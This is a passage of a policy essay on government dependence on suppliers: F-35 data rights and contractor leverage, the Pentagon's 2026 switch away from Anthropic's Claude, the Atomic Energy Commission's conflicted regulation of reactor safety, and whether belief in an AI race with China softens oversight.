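Most of the fall in the number of suppliers came before 1998, when defence budgets were shrinking, and mergers have tended to speed up when budgets fall. New programmes are also rare, so a firm that loses one competition may not be able to keep its designers employed until the next. The Heritage Foundation (2022) puts more weight on barriers to newcomers, such as the billions of dollars a shipyard costs and the expense of complying with procurement rules. Regulators have challenged some mergers, and Lockheed Martin dropped its planned purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it.

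About 90% of the Pentagon's contract actions are competitive, but only 50–60% of its contract spending is. For major weapons and equipment, the competitive share of spending is 15–40%. Many of the non-competitive awards are sole-source extensions of contracts that several firms once competed for.

### Drawings the government does not own

A government that owns full technical data for a weapon can ask other firms to repair or upgrade it. Under American defence rules, whoever paid to develop a technology generally gets the stronger rights over its data. The Pentagon applies this test to each separable component, so a maker can keep the data for a few parts it developed with its own money, even if taxpayers funded most of the system. Officials call the resulting gaps in the government's data "Swiss cheese" data rights. Competitors cannot take over a system when essential parts are missing from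 the drawings, so upgrades go back to the original maker.

Some research that the government reimburses counts as the contractor's own spending. The law also stops officials from demanding more than the standard data rights as a condition of winning a contract. According to the Department of Defense, industry asked for these rules and has long supported them. Officials can still negotiate for more data rights, and they have the best chance while several firms are competing. They can also design a system with each proprietary part connected through a published interface, so that another firm's part could replace it.

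Hold-up would matter less if the government knew what the work cost, and Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 to give it that information. When competition does not set the price of a large contract, the contractor must give the government its cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they are not, the government can reclaim the overcharge. The Act directly addresses information asymmetry, but it has gaps.

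Suppliers must provide certified cost data only above a money threshold. In a 2019 review, the Pentagon's inspector general found that TransDigm, a maker of aircraft parts, had earned excess profits on 46 of the 47 parts examined, about $16m in all, although the contracting officers had followed the rules. Most of the orders were too small to require certified data. Commercial items are also exempt, under a rule Congress created in the 1990s to speed up purchasing, and they have made up more than 88% of the Pentagon's new awards since 2011. Competition takes the place of cost data for most of these, such as office supplies, but not for a commercial weapon part that only one firm makes. Certified data also show only what a job cost, so an inefficient firm can accurately certify costs that are higher than they should be.

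### The F-35

The F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with engines from Pratt & Whitney, is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that keeping the aircraft flying, including crews, repairs, spare parts and modifications, will cost the United States $1.6 trillion up to 2088, compared with the $1.3 trillion estimate GAO reported in 2021. Between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years, the share of time that an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time that it could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%.

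Lack of technical data is one reason. In 2014 GAO warned that data the Pentagon did not secure early might be unavailable or unaffordable later, and recommended a long-term plan for getting it. The Pentagon agreed but had not fully carried out the recommendation twelve years later. By 2023 many F-35 projects to help military mechanics do more of the work had failed to start, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with the vendors dragged on. Mechanics still cannot repair some serious corrosion without the contractor's help. The military services must take over management of sustainment by October 2027, but in 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had not decided which jobs to do itself or what data it would need for them.

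The programme office pays Lockheed Martin extra fees for good results. Between 2020 and 2023, it offered fees for availability rates well below those the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps required. The office and the company also adjusted the measured rates each quarter to exclude problems that were not the company's fault, such as delays the services had caused. GAO found that the adjustments appeared to follow the contract. But in 19 of 39 performance periods they lifted the company into a higher fee band. It collected more than $55m for availability, rather than the roughly $30m it would have earned on the unadjusted rates, while actual availability barely improved, if at all.

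Officials told GAO that the thresholds were low partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations", and partly because they had to choose one target for many countries' air forces and sign the contract on time. In the 2024 contract they dropped availability and rewarded one measure of parts supply instead. They lowered the target for that measure from 82% in 2023 to 77%, one point above what Lockheed Martin was already achieving, and said the incentive was partly meant to keep the company engaged in talks over the next contract. The resulting fee was about $3m on a $1.6bn contract. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the contracts match what the services need. The department refused, partly because it could not change the current contract without lengthy negotiations.

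Dependence does not explain all of this. The programme office admits that it and the services put buying aircraft ahead of building repair depots and underestimated how many spare parts they needed. Some of the fall in 2025 happened because the Air Force accepted new jets whose software was late. Pratt & Whitney, the sole engine contractor, has met its sustainment targets since 2022, after responding to problems that GAO had raised. Forecast International's *The F-35 Program is Costing More and Doing Less, GAO Says* (2024) quotes the programme office's spokesman as saying that the yearly cost of each aircraft fell by 34% between 2014 and 2022, from $9.4m to $6.2m. A growing fleet with a longer life can still cost more in total.

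### Prices, oversight and what the government buys

Critics of dependence on contractors often treat three claims as one: that it raises prices, that it weakens oversight, and that contractors end up deciding what the government buys. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence that consolidation raised prices is weaker than the fall from 51 firms to five would suggest. The Department of Defense reports that studies have not found a strong correlation between consolidation and the price of weapons programmes. In a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that the mergers of the 1990s led to more awards without competition and more contracts that reimburse the firm's costs, but they found no significant rise in the cost of large weapons systems. They argue that the government can resist higher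 prices because it is often the only customer. It is least able to do so once a weapon is in service and only one firm can make a replacement part, which is where the TransDigm review found excess profits.

The evidence for softer oversight is stronger, at least in the F-35 programme. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a benchmark, and the services had written down the availability they needed. The programme office then agreed to pay for less, and its officials named the contractor's leverage as a reason. This comes close to showing that oversight shifted and why. But a contractor can have leverage in a negotiation without changing what officials want, and the office seems to have pushed back. Lockheed Martin earned about $114m of the $269m in fees offered for availability and supply between 2020 and 2023, and the office changed one formula because it had overstated the company's performance,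 though it did not document the change. GAO and the inspector general, who do not need Lockheed Martin's cooperation on the next contract, have published all of this.

More basically, the programme office cannot check everything it pays for. The Pentagon owns the spare parts that are not installed in aircraft, but it has no complete record of how many it has bought or where they all are. For some of its counts in 2026, it used data that contractors gave to visiting officials. An overseer in that position can miss an error in the company's favour even if it has no sympathy for the company.

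The claim that contractors decide what the government buys is the hardest to test. In the Druyun affair, a company gained contracts through one official, but the case is little evidence about ordinary awards. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), found little evidence that members of Congress steer contracts to their districts, although many people assume that they do. A study of awards would not show, however, how hard it is to cancel a programme that already employs people in many places. The clearest evidence of industry influence concerns the terms of purchase, because firms asked for the data-rights rules that later tie the government to them. The evidence that firms influence the choice of weapons is weaker. Putting new jets ahead of repair depots suited Lockheed Martin, but the services wanted more jets too.

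### Replacing Claude

AI suppliers differ from weapons makers in two helpful ways. They have millions of other customers, so none of them needs the Pentagon to survive, and several sell products that can do roughly the same job. The Pentagon was already buying information technology more competitively than most things, according to GovWin IQ's *Competition Rates for DoD IT Contract Dollars Outpaces Overall Levels* (2022). In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's models from the Pentagon and its contractors, with six months to remove them. This was an unusually good test of how hard it is to switch suppliers.

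Anthropic's Claude was at that point the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a person close to the software company Palantir says that installing a different model there is simple. Getting security approval and rebuilding everything that connects to the model take longer. Users must also learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

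Early reports suggested the move would be long and costly. Air Force Times (2026), carrying a Reuters report, quoted a contractor who thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The armed forces use Palantir's Maven to analyse intelligence and select targets. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching data sets by hand in Excel. Others put off the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

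The move away from Anthropic was faster than that, taking about seven months, slightly more than the six that Hegseth had allowed. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, cites Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had switched months before. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that the BBC learned at the start of October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. By comparison, GAO has been asking the Pentagon to sort out its F-35 data since 2014.

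The Pentagon's losses are harder to determine. Michael, who had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok faster. An anonymous official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The difference mostly reflects restrictions on the government's platform, which did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. A clearer loss came in June, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

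Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). With several vendors already approved, the next switch should be easier than this one. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently begun using a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Removing an embedded supplier, by contrast, took months.

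Some lock-in has probably moved to the companies that connect the models to the government's data. Palantir kept Maven while the model inside it changed, and its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1bn. Replacing Maven would mean moving its data connections, workflows and trained users all at once. There may also be fewer new model suppliers than there appear to be. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals calling small defence start-ups after the ban, but a start-up without its own frontier model can add to the choice of tools, not of developers.

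Civilian agencies, which did not have to leave Anthropic, show a more ordinary kind of dependence. Claude's introductory price of $1 was due to end on 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). A 40% discount on whatever an agency uses, with no minimum purchase, replaces it (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI's arrangement, which now runs through 2028, also charges by usage (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies therefore spent about a year building habits around a nearly free product before usage-based pricing began.

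An agency that buys no minimum amount can leave whenever it likes, which no F-35 customer can do. But a chatbot sold to the public is a commercial product, so the agency would not normally see certified cost data, and it has no independent way to judge the list price that the developer discounts by 40%. The agency does not own the model either, so the developer decides when to retire a version that staff have learned to use, and no other firm can keep that version running. The agency is protected only while a competitor sells something similar and the agency's own systems can accept it.

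## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 to January 1975. Unlike the Pentagon, which does not have to decide whether a weapon is safe enough to sell to the public, the AEC had to decide whether nuclear power stations were safe enough while also trying to persuade companies to build them. Historians have since read its internal files, so the record of how this dual mandate affected safety work is unusually detailed.

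*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) covers the years from 1963 to 1971. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, and he reports that the NRC gave him full access and left the conclusions to him. The NRC might have welcomed criticism of the AEC, or might not have, since it inherited oversight of the AEC's reactors.

### Three jobs and one overseer

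Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons. The law gave the government a monopoly on the technology. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how it also created a new class of secret information called "restricted data". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly. It made the AEC responsible for encouraging private companies to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes and for writing rules to protect the public from radiation. The agency also continued to make weapons.

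Companies hesitated because reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin them. The AEC offered to do some of their research in its own laboratories and to waive its fuel charges for seven years. The officials who drafted its first safety rules wanted to protect the public without frightening off investors. At this stage the government was more eager for nuclear power than the industry, partly because officials did not want to fall behind the Soviet Union.

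In 1952 the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000, a ratio of about twenty to one. The ratio was still about seventeen to one in 1969. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, notes that the government had previously hired companies to run its plants only during national emergencies. General Electric ran the AEC's plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and also designed power reactors that the AEC licensed. Contractors carried out the safety experiments too, so the regulators depended on them to learn whether a reactor's safety equipment would work.

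Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and by the early 1960s it authorised the agency's whole budget. Most agencies answer to several committees and can play one against another, but the AEC, in Walker's words, "had nowhere else to go". The committee pushed the AEC hard, mostly for more reactors sooner. In 1956 its Democrats narrowly failed to pass a bill ordering the AEC to build six reactors. Chet Holifield, who became the committee's most powerful member, regularly complained that licensing took too long.

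### The accident study of 1964–65

Companies would not build reactors without insurance, and no private insurer would cover the worst accident. The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate how bad such an accident could be. The lab's report, WASH-740, gave a worst case of 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7bn of property damage. It included a guess that the chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Later in 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500m of government cover to the $60m that private insurers offered. If damages exceeded that total, victims would have to ask Congress for more.

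The Act covered only reactors licensed before August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked the AEC, almost in passing, for an updated study before it requested an extension. Clifford Beck, the agency's deputy director of regulation, led the study, and Brookhaven again did the calculations.

Reactors had become larger since 1957. The Brookhaven team, led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, assumed that all the safety equipment failed at a 1,000-megawatt plant and that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, had a large hole in it. The accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17bn of damage. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths, but the team left out casualty figures because they were so uncertain and would cause an outcry.

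Beck hoped that a low probability would offset these consequences, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate it. From records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, its analysts were 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the true chance were one in 500, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)^1,500, or about 5%. With 100 reactors running, one in 500 would mean a disaster roughly every five years. The analysts believed the real risk was much smaller, and expert judgement put it as low as one in a billion, but the operating record was too short to show that.

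The study put the AEC in a difficult position. The coal industry and opponents of nuclear power would quote the damage figures. But if Brookhaven assumed that the safety equipment worked, it would find that very little radiation escaped, and Congress might wonder why the industry needed government insurance.

In January 1965, two months before he told the AEC's five commissioners about the problem, Beck discussed the drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. Harold Vann, the committee's chairman, recommended sending Congress only a brief statement. One commissioner, the lawyer John Palfrey, objected that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on city dwellers, whose neighbourhoods it was considering as reactor sites, yet too large for the manufacturers to bear. He argued that withholding the study would look even worse.

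The commissioners sided with Vann. In June they sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, which Holifield had approved in draft. In it they reported that a major accident was less likely than people had thought in 1957 but could do "substantially more" damage. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. The AEC also made an informal deal with the coal lobby, which stopped attacking reactor safety in return for the AEC's silence about air pollution from coal. Even Palfrey went along. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor in California, asked for the report, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for ten years.

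Walker thinks scientists lost little when the AEC withheld the study, because it mainly confirmed that a large reactor does more harm than a small one if every safeguard fails. But he also concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is the clearest case of capture in the AEC's record. Congress had asked for an estimate, the industry asked officials to withhold it, and the officials did so. The evidence is weakest on whether the industry's request caused the decision, because the AEC's own development staff were urging the same thing and the commissioners had their own reasons to agree.

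### Why larger reactors needed emergency cooling

A reactor's core consists of long metal tubes, called cladding, filled with uranium pellets. Splitting uranium nuclei heats the pellets, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. Control rods can stop the splitting almost at once, but radioactive material that has already built up in the fuel keeps producing heat, called decay heat. At first this is about 7% of the reactor's previous heat output. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would still be producing about 210 megawatts of heat just after it shut down.

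If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water rushes out and the core can overheat within seconds. The emergency core cooling system is a set of tanks, pumps and sprays meant to cover the core with fresh water before it melts.

Engineers expected the containment buildings of the small reactors of the 1950s to hold the radiation in even if the core melted. By 1966 manufacturers were selling much larger reactors without enlarging the containment to match. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed every application, realised that a large molten core might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome. Emergency cooling had become the last dependable defence, and nobody had tested it in a real accident.

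In August 1966 the panel drafted a strongly worded letter calling for two years of vigorous research and for designs that could survive a meltdown. Some members had agreed to approve two new reactors, Dresden III near Chicago and Indian Point II near New York, on the understanding that the letter would go out. The commissioners asked the panel to hold the letter back because they worried that the public would misunderstand it, and Indian Point already had local opponents. They offered to set up a task force instead, and the panel reluctantly agreed. The panel's concerns still had some practical effect, as the manufacturers improved the cooling systems of both reactors.

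Six of the twelve task force members came from industry, and five, not counting the chairman, came from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. William Ergen, the chairman, warned that this mix might make the report too optimistic, and he and a minority considered publishing a dissent. In its October 1967 report, the task force expressed confidence in existing cooling systems but acknowledged that a meltdown might breach the containment. The AEC published the report with a press release that mentioned none of its findings, and removed the report number that would have made it easier to find.

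Research on emergency cooling moved slowly. The main project was LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests), a small reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. In January 1964 officials expected to run the decisive experiment by the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 they expected it in late 1974. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the work badly. The AEC changed the project's purpose partway through and insisted on building it to strict quality standards.

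Safety research was also short of money. Milton Shaw, who directed both reactor development and safety research, had orders to speed up development of the fast breeder, a new reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. He cut safety research on ordinary reactors from more than $30m a year in the mid-1960s to about $23m between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were ordering many of them. The regulatory staff wanted results from this research but had no control over its budget. Reactor manufacturers thought much of it unnecessary, and White House budget officials asked why it was needed if the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

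### The failed tests and the hurried rule

In November and December 1970 another contractor, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, ran four experiments on a model reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. The engineers simulated an accident by letting the cooling water escape through a break, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

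Nobody had predicted this result, so engineers had less reason to trust the calculations they used for full-sized reactors. It did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model had only one loop of pipe, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other ways to reach the core.

Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee raised a different concern, that overheated cladding could block the flow of water. Zirconium, the metal in the cladding, reacts with steam when it is very hot, which gives off heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter into a heap that water cannot flow through. Manufacturers maintained that cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480 Celsius), but the Oak Ridge researchers found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500 degrees and after 35 minutes at 1,950. Hot tubes could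 also swell and block the water. The researchers found that they could swell by more than 100%, when industry tests had suggested 60% at most.

Harold Price, the director of regulation, told the advisory panel in March 1971 that his staff were no longer sure they could vouch for several reactors awaiting licences. He set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer, and wanted no public discussion until it had reported. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" after learning that the model reactor had already been sent for rebuilding, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs by the summer unless more funds arrived.

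The AEC did not even tell the Joint Committee. Two of the committee's members found out during a visit to Idaho, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the committee only after that. The Washington Post put the story on its front page on 26 May. The AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling on 19 June, before Hanauer's task force had finished its report and while some of the task force's members still considered the computer models unproven. The Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing three days later. More than fifty applications were waiting, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

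Under the interim criteria, a manufacturer had to calculate that in the worst pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees, that no more than 1% of it would react with steam or water, and that it would cool before it became brittle. The manufacturer also had to assume that none of the emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would reach the core, which excluded between a quarter and a third of the supply from the calculation. The criteria constrained operation enough that two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida were expected to lose 7–8% of their peak power, and Shaw complained that the criteria were too strict.

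The limit of 2,300 degrees was hard to defend on its own, because the Oak Ridge results showed that cladding could turn brittle well below that temperature if it stayed hot for long enough. The limit therefore protected a reactor only if the water arrived quickly, and confidence that it would was based on the same calculations that the Idaho tests had put in doubt.

### The dissenters

In 1971 William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the interim criteria, because a limit of 2,300 degrees might not always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. He does not seem to have been looking for reasons to stop the industry, since in 1964 he had scolded the Brookhaven team for being too pessimistic and warned that their study would harm nuclear power.

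An AEC licensing board similarly announced that December that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to license Indian Point II. The agency then held public hearings on the criteria in Bethesda, Maryland, from January 1972 into the summer of 1973. Time reported that the critics there represented a coalition of sixty citizen groups. Some of their best witnesses worked for the government, including Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff, who testified that the computer models did not justify the agency's confidence.

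In September 1972, *Science* reporter Robert Gillette wrote four articles on reactor safety, describing researchers at AEC laboratories who believed that the agency's development staff were holding up safety work and discouraging open discussion of it. The following year, Alvin Weinberg lost his post as director of Oak Ridge. He later recalled that Holifield had told him to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety, but Weinberg had also quarrelled with Shaw over which kind of reactor to develop.

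The hearings did change the rule. At the end of 1973, the AEC adopted final criteria that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and restricted how much of a tube's thickness could react with steam. The same year, the agency took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin had a harder time. They worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, where the agency had set up a programme in 1963 to study the health effects of radiation. Tamplin's trouble began when he helped the AEC by rebutting Ernest Sternglass, a physicist who had blamed fallout from bomb tests for a huge number of infant deaths. Tamplin showed that Sternglass's estimate was at least a hundred times too high, but his own estimate was still as many as 4,000 deaths. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, asked him to publish that estimate separately,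 in a technical journal, and Tamplin refused.

In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin warned that if every American received the permitted dose of 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancers annually. Most radiation experts rejected this, mainly because no plausible number of reactors could expose the whole country to the limit. An AEC commissioner estimated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. Gofman and Tamplin's assumption about exposure was far-fetched, but their estimate of the risk per rad was more reasonable, at about one extra cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive one rad. Radiation-protection bodies use a similar estimate today.

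Seaborg argued against firing or censoring Gofman and Tamplin and wanted to answer them in public. But at Livermore, an associate director heavily edited one of Tamplin's papers, and in 1970 the laboratory transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff members. The AEC blamed budget cuts. Walker rejects that explanation and calls the reduction "retaliatory in intent and effect". By then Gofman was hurting his own case by calling his critics liars and incompetents.

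Meanwhile, the AEC's own regulatory staff privately proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from reactors by more than the tenfold reduction Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. The commissioners agreed, but the Joint Committee objected, and in March 1970 the agency settled for telling reactor owners to keep releases "as low as practicable". It proposed numerical targets in June 1971.

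### Was the agency captured?

The regulators often refused what the industry wanted. They kept reactors out of big cities, although utilities wanted to build there to save on transmission costs. They opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California because of the earthquake risk, and the utility withdrew its application. The AEC also published stricter guidance on building and inspecting the steel vessels around reactor cores, even though manufacturers insisted that the vessels could not burst. Walker rejects the charge that the agency was in "meek and heedless complicity" with the industry, and these decisions support him.

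He also finds that the cooling problem proved solvable, given time and money. The Idaho model was a poor copy of a real reactor, and the AEC's assumptions about accidents were harsh. But by Kwak's standard this is a weak defence of what the officials did in 1971, because they could not have known how later tests would turn out. Even Hanauer, who knew more about the problem than almost anybody, did not know how much trouble they were in.

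The dual mandate seems to have harmed research spending and publication more than decisions about particular reactors. A regulator can be strict with every application and still miss a danger if the promoters control the research budget. Officials who want a technology to succeed also have a reason to keep quiet about unwelcome results. The AEC was free to publish the 1965 study and chose not to, whereas today's American AI testing unit cannot publish its assessments.

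Industry's responsibility is harder to show. In the spring of 1971, after news of the failed tests came out, industry representatives were among those who demanded a full report, because they could not answer their customers' questions. The secrecy came from officials who feared licensing delays, and the pressure for the breeder came from the commissioners, the Joint Committee and later the White House. Carpenter and Moss would not count these as capture, because industry did not cause them. But the public was no better protected than it would have been under capture, since an agency that believes in its technology can behave like a captured one without being lobbied.

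The AEC also failed as a promoter. Walker concludes that it turned "a worrisome technical question" into "a public relations disaster", because it tried to reassure people before it had worked out the answer. Critics who suspected the agency of hiding things turned out to be right, which made their mistaken claims harder to refute.

### Did splitting the agency help?

A court and a new chairman made the AEC stricter before Congress ended its dual mandate. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland that the AEC was not taking its environmental duties seriously. James Schlesinger, an economist who replaced Seaborg as chairman that August, chose not to appeal. He also removed Price, and in October he told a meeting of nuclear companies not to expect the AEC to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles".

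President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), on 11 October 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over weapons, laboratories and reactor development. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977, so the department that now installs OpenAI's models at Los Alamos descends from the promotional half of the AEC.

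Much about the regulator stayed the same when the NRC replaced the AEC. Its first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC with their files and arguments. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, who doubted the emergency cooling at twenty reactors, challenged the AEC's refusal to shut them down or cut their power. The NRC had replaced the AEC as the defendant by the time the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in May 1975.

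The split did give the regulator its own research office. This mattered because the AEC had already separated its regulatory staff physically by housing them in a different town from the rest of the agency, and Beck had complained in the 1960s that the distance made it harder to follow and influence the safety experiments. An independent regulator that cannot commission its own tests may know less than one that works alongside the promoters.

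The new agency was also more willing to disown an optimistic study. In August 1974 the AEC had released a draft report on accident risk, written by a team under the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, that found the danger to the public negligible. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club calculated that the risk was more than 400 times greater. Gruss, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, quotes one of the critics, the physicist David Inglis, as saying that the report came from people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise". This was a fair point about motive, but it did not show that the report was wrong. After outside reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainties, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, a step the AEC of 1965 seems very unlikely to have taken.

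Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water slowly leaked out, and operators who misread their instruments turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held. For more than a decade, regulators and researchers had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe. Industry engineers had objected, and although they had a commercial interest in doing so, they were right that likelier accidents needed more work.

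President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that the NRC's organisation, staff and attitudes left it unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety, and that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how it regulated. By then the NRC had been independent for four years, and Congress had abolished the Joint Committee two years earlier, so neither the dual mandate nor the single friendly overseer could explain these findings. But the NRC had inherited its habits and many of its senior staff from the AEC.

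## Does a shared story of a race with China soften oversight?

In the 1950s, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission pushed nuclear power partly because they did not want to fall behind the Soviet Union, and no company had to persuade them. Many American officials now think about AI in the same way, with China as the rival. If they are right about China, acting on that view is ordinary policy. But even if nobody offers them anything, belief in a race may soften their oversight, as a job offer might.

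An official who believes in the race sees a developer's speed as good for the whole country and a month-long safety check as a month lost to China. Suppose a one-month review has a 5% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause $10bn of damage, which makes the review worth $500m to the public. If the delay costs the developer $200m, an official who counts both sums should order the review. Now suppose the official also believes that the delay raises China's chance of taking the lead by 0.1 percentage points, and values the lead at $1 trillion. That adds $1bn to the cost, and the review no longer looks worthwhile. If the increase is only 0.02 points, the added cost is $200m and the official should still order the review. Nobody can measure the increase to within a tenth of a point, and the developer gains whenever officials believe the higher figure.

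The usual safeguards do little here. The official has no job offer to disclose, and paying more for honest reports, as Laffont and Tirole's model recommends, changes nothing because the official already thinks the report is honest. This makes the race story a strong candidate for what Kwak calls cultural capture. It also complicates Carpenter and Moss's test of whether rules moved away from the public interest, because officials who equate that interest with staying ahead of China will see a looser rule as a move towards it. Anyone applying the test therefore has to ask where the belief about China came from and whether it was reasonable at the time.

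### The missile gap

In a well-documented mistake, the United States overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Politicians and journalists called the difference the missile gap.

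*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the origin of the figure of 500. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, assuming that the factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the tail numbers and found that the batches were of five. The bomber forecast collapsed just as the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and according to Kaplan, the Air Force analysts then forecast the same number of ICBMs instead.

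The agencies' estimates then differed roughly in line with their budget interests. In the February 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the CIA about 140. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50 missiles in all from the same data. By September 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union for the agencies to put the true figure at 10 to 25 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number of Soviet ICBMs at four.

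A contractor helped spread the overestimate of Soviet missiles. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, and had been an aide to Senator Stuart Symington when Symington ran the Air Force. In 1958 Lanphier told Symington that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. Symington took him to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who had a committee investigate. It found nothing to support the claim and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, still told President Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. The Air Force stood to gain a larger budget, Convair a larger contract and Symington a campaign issue. But the Air Force had its own reasons to overestimate, so it is hard to say that Convair caused much of the error.

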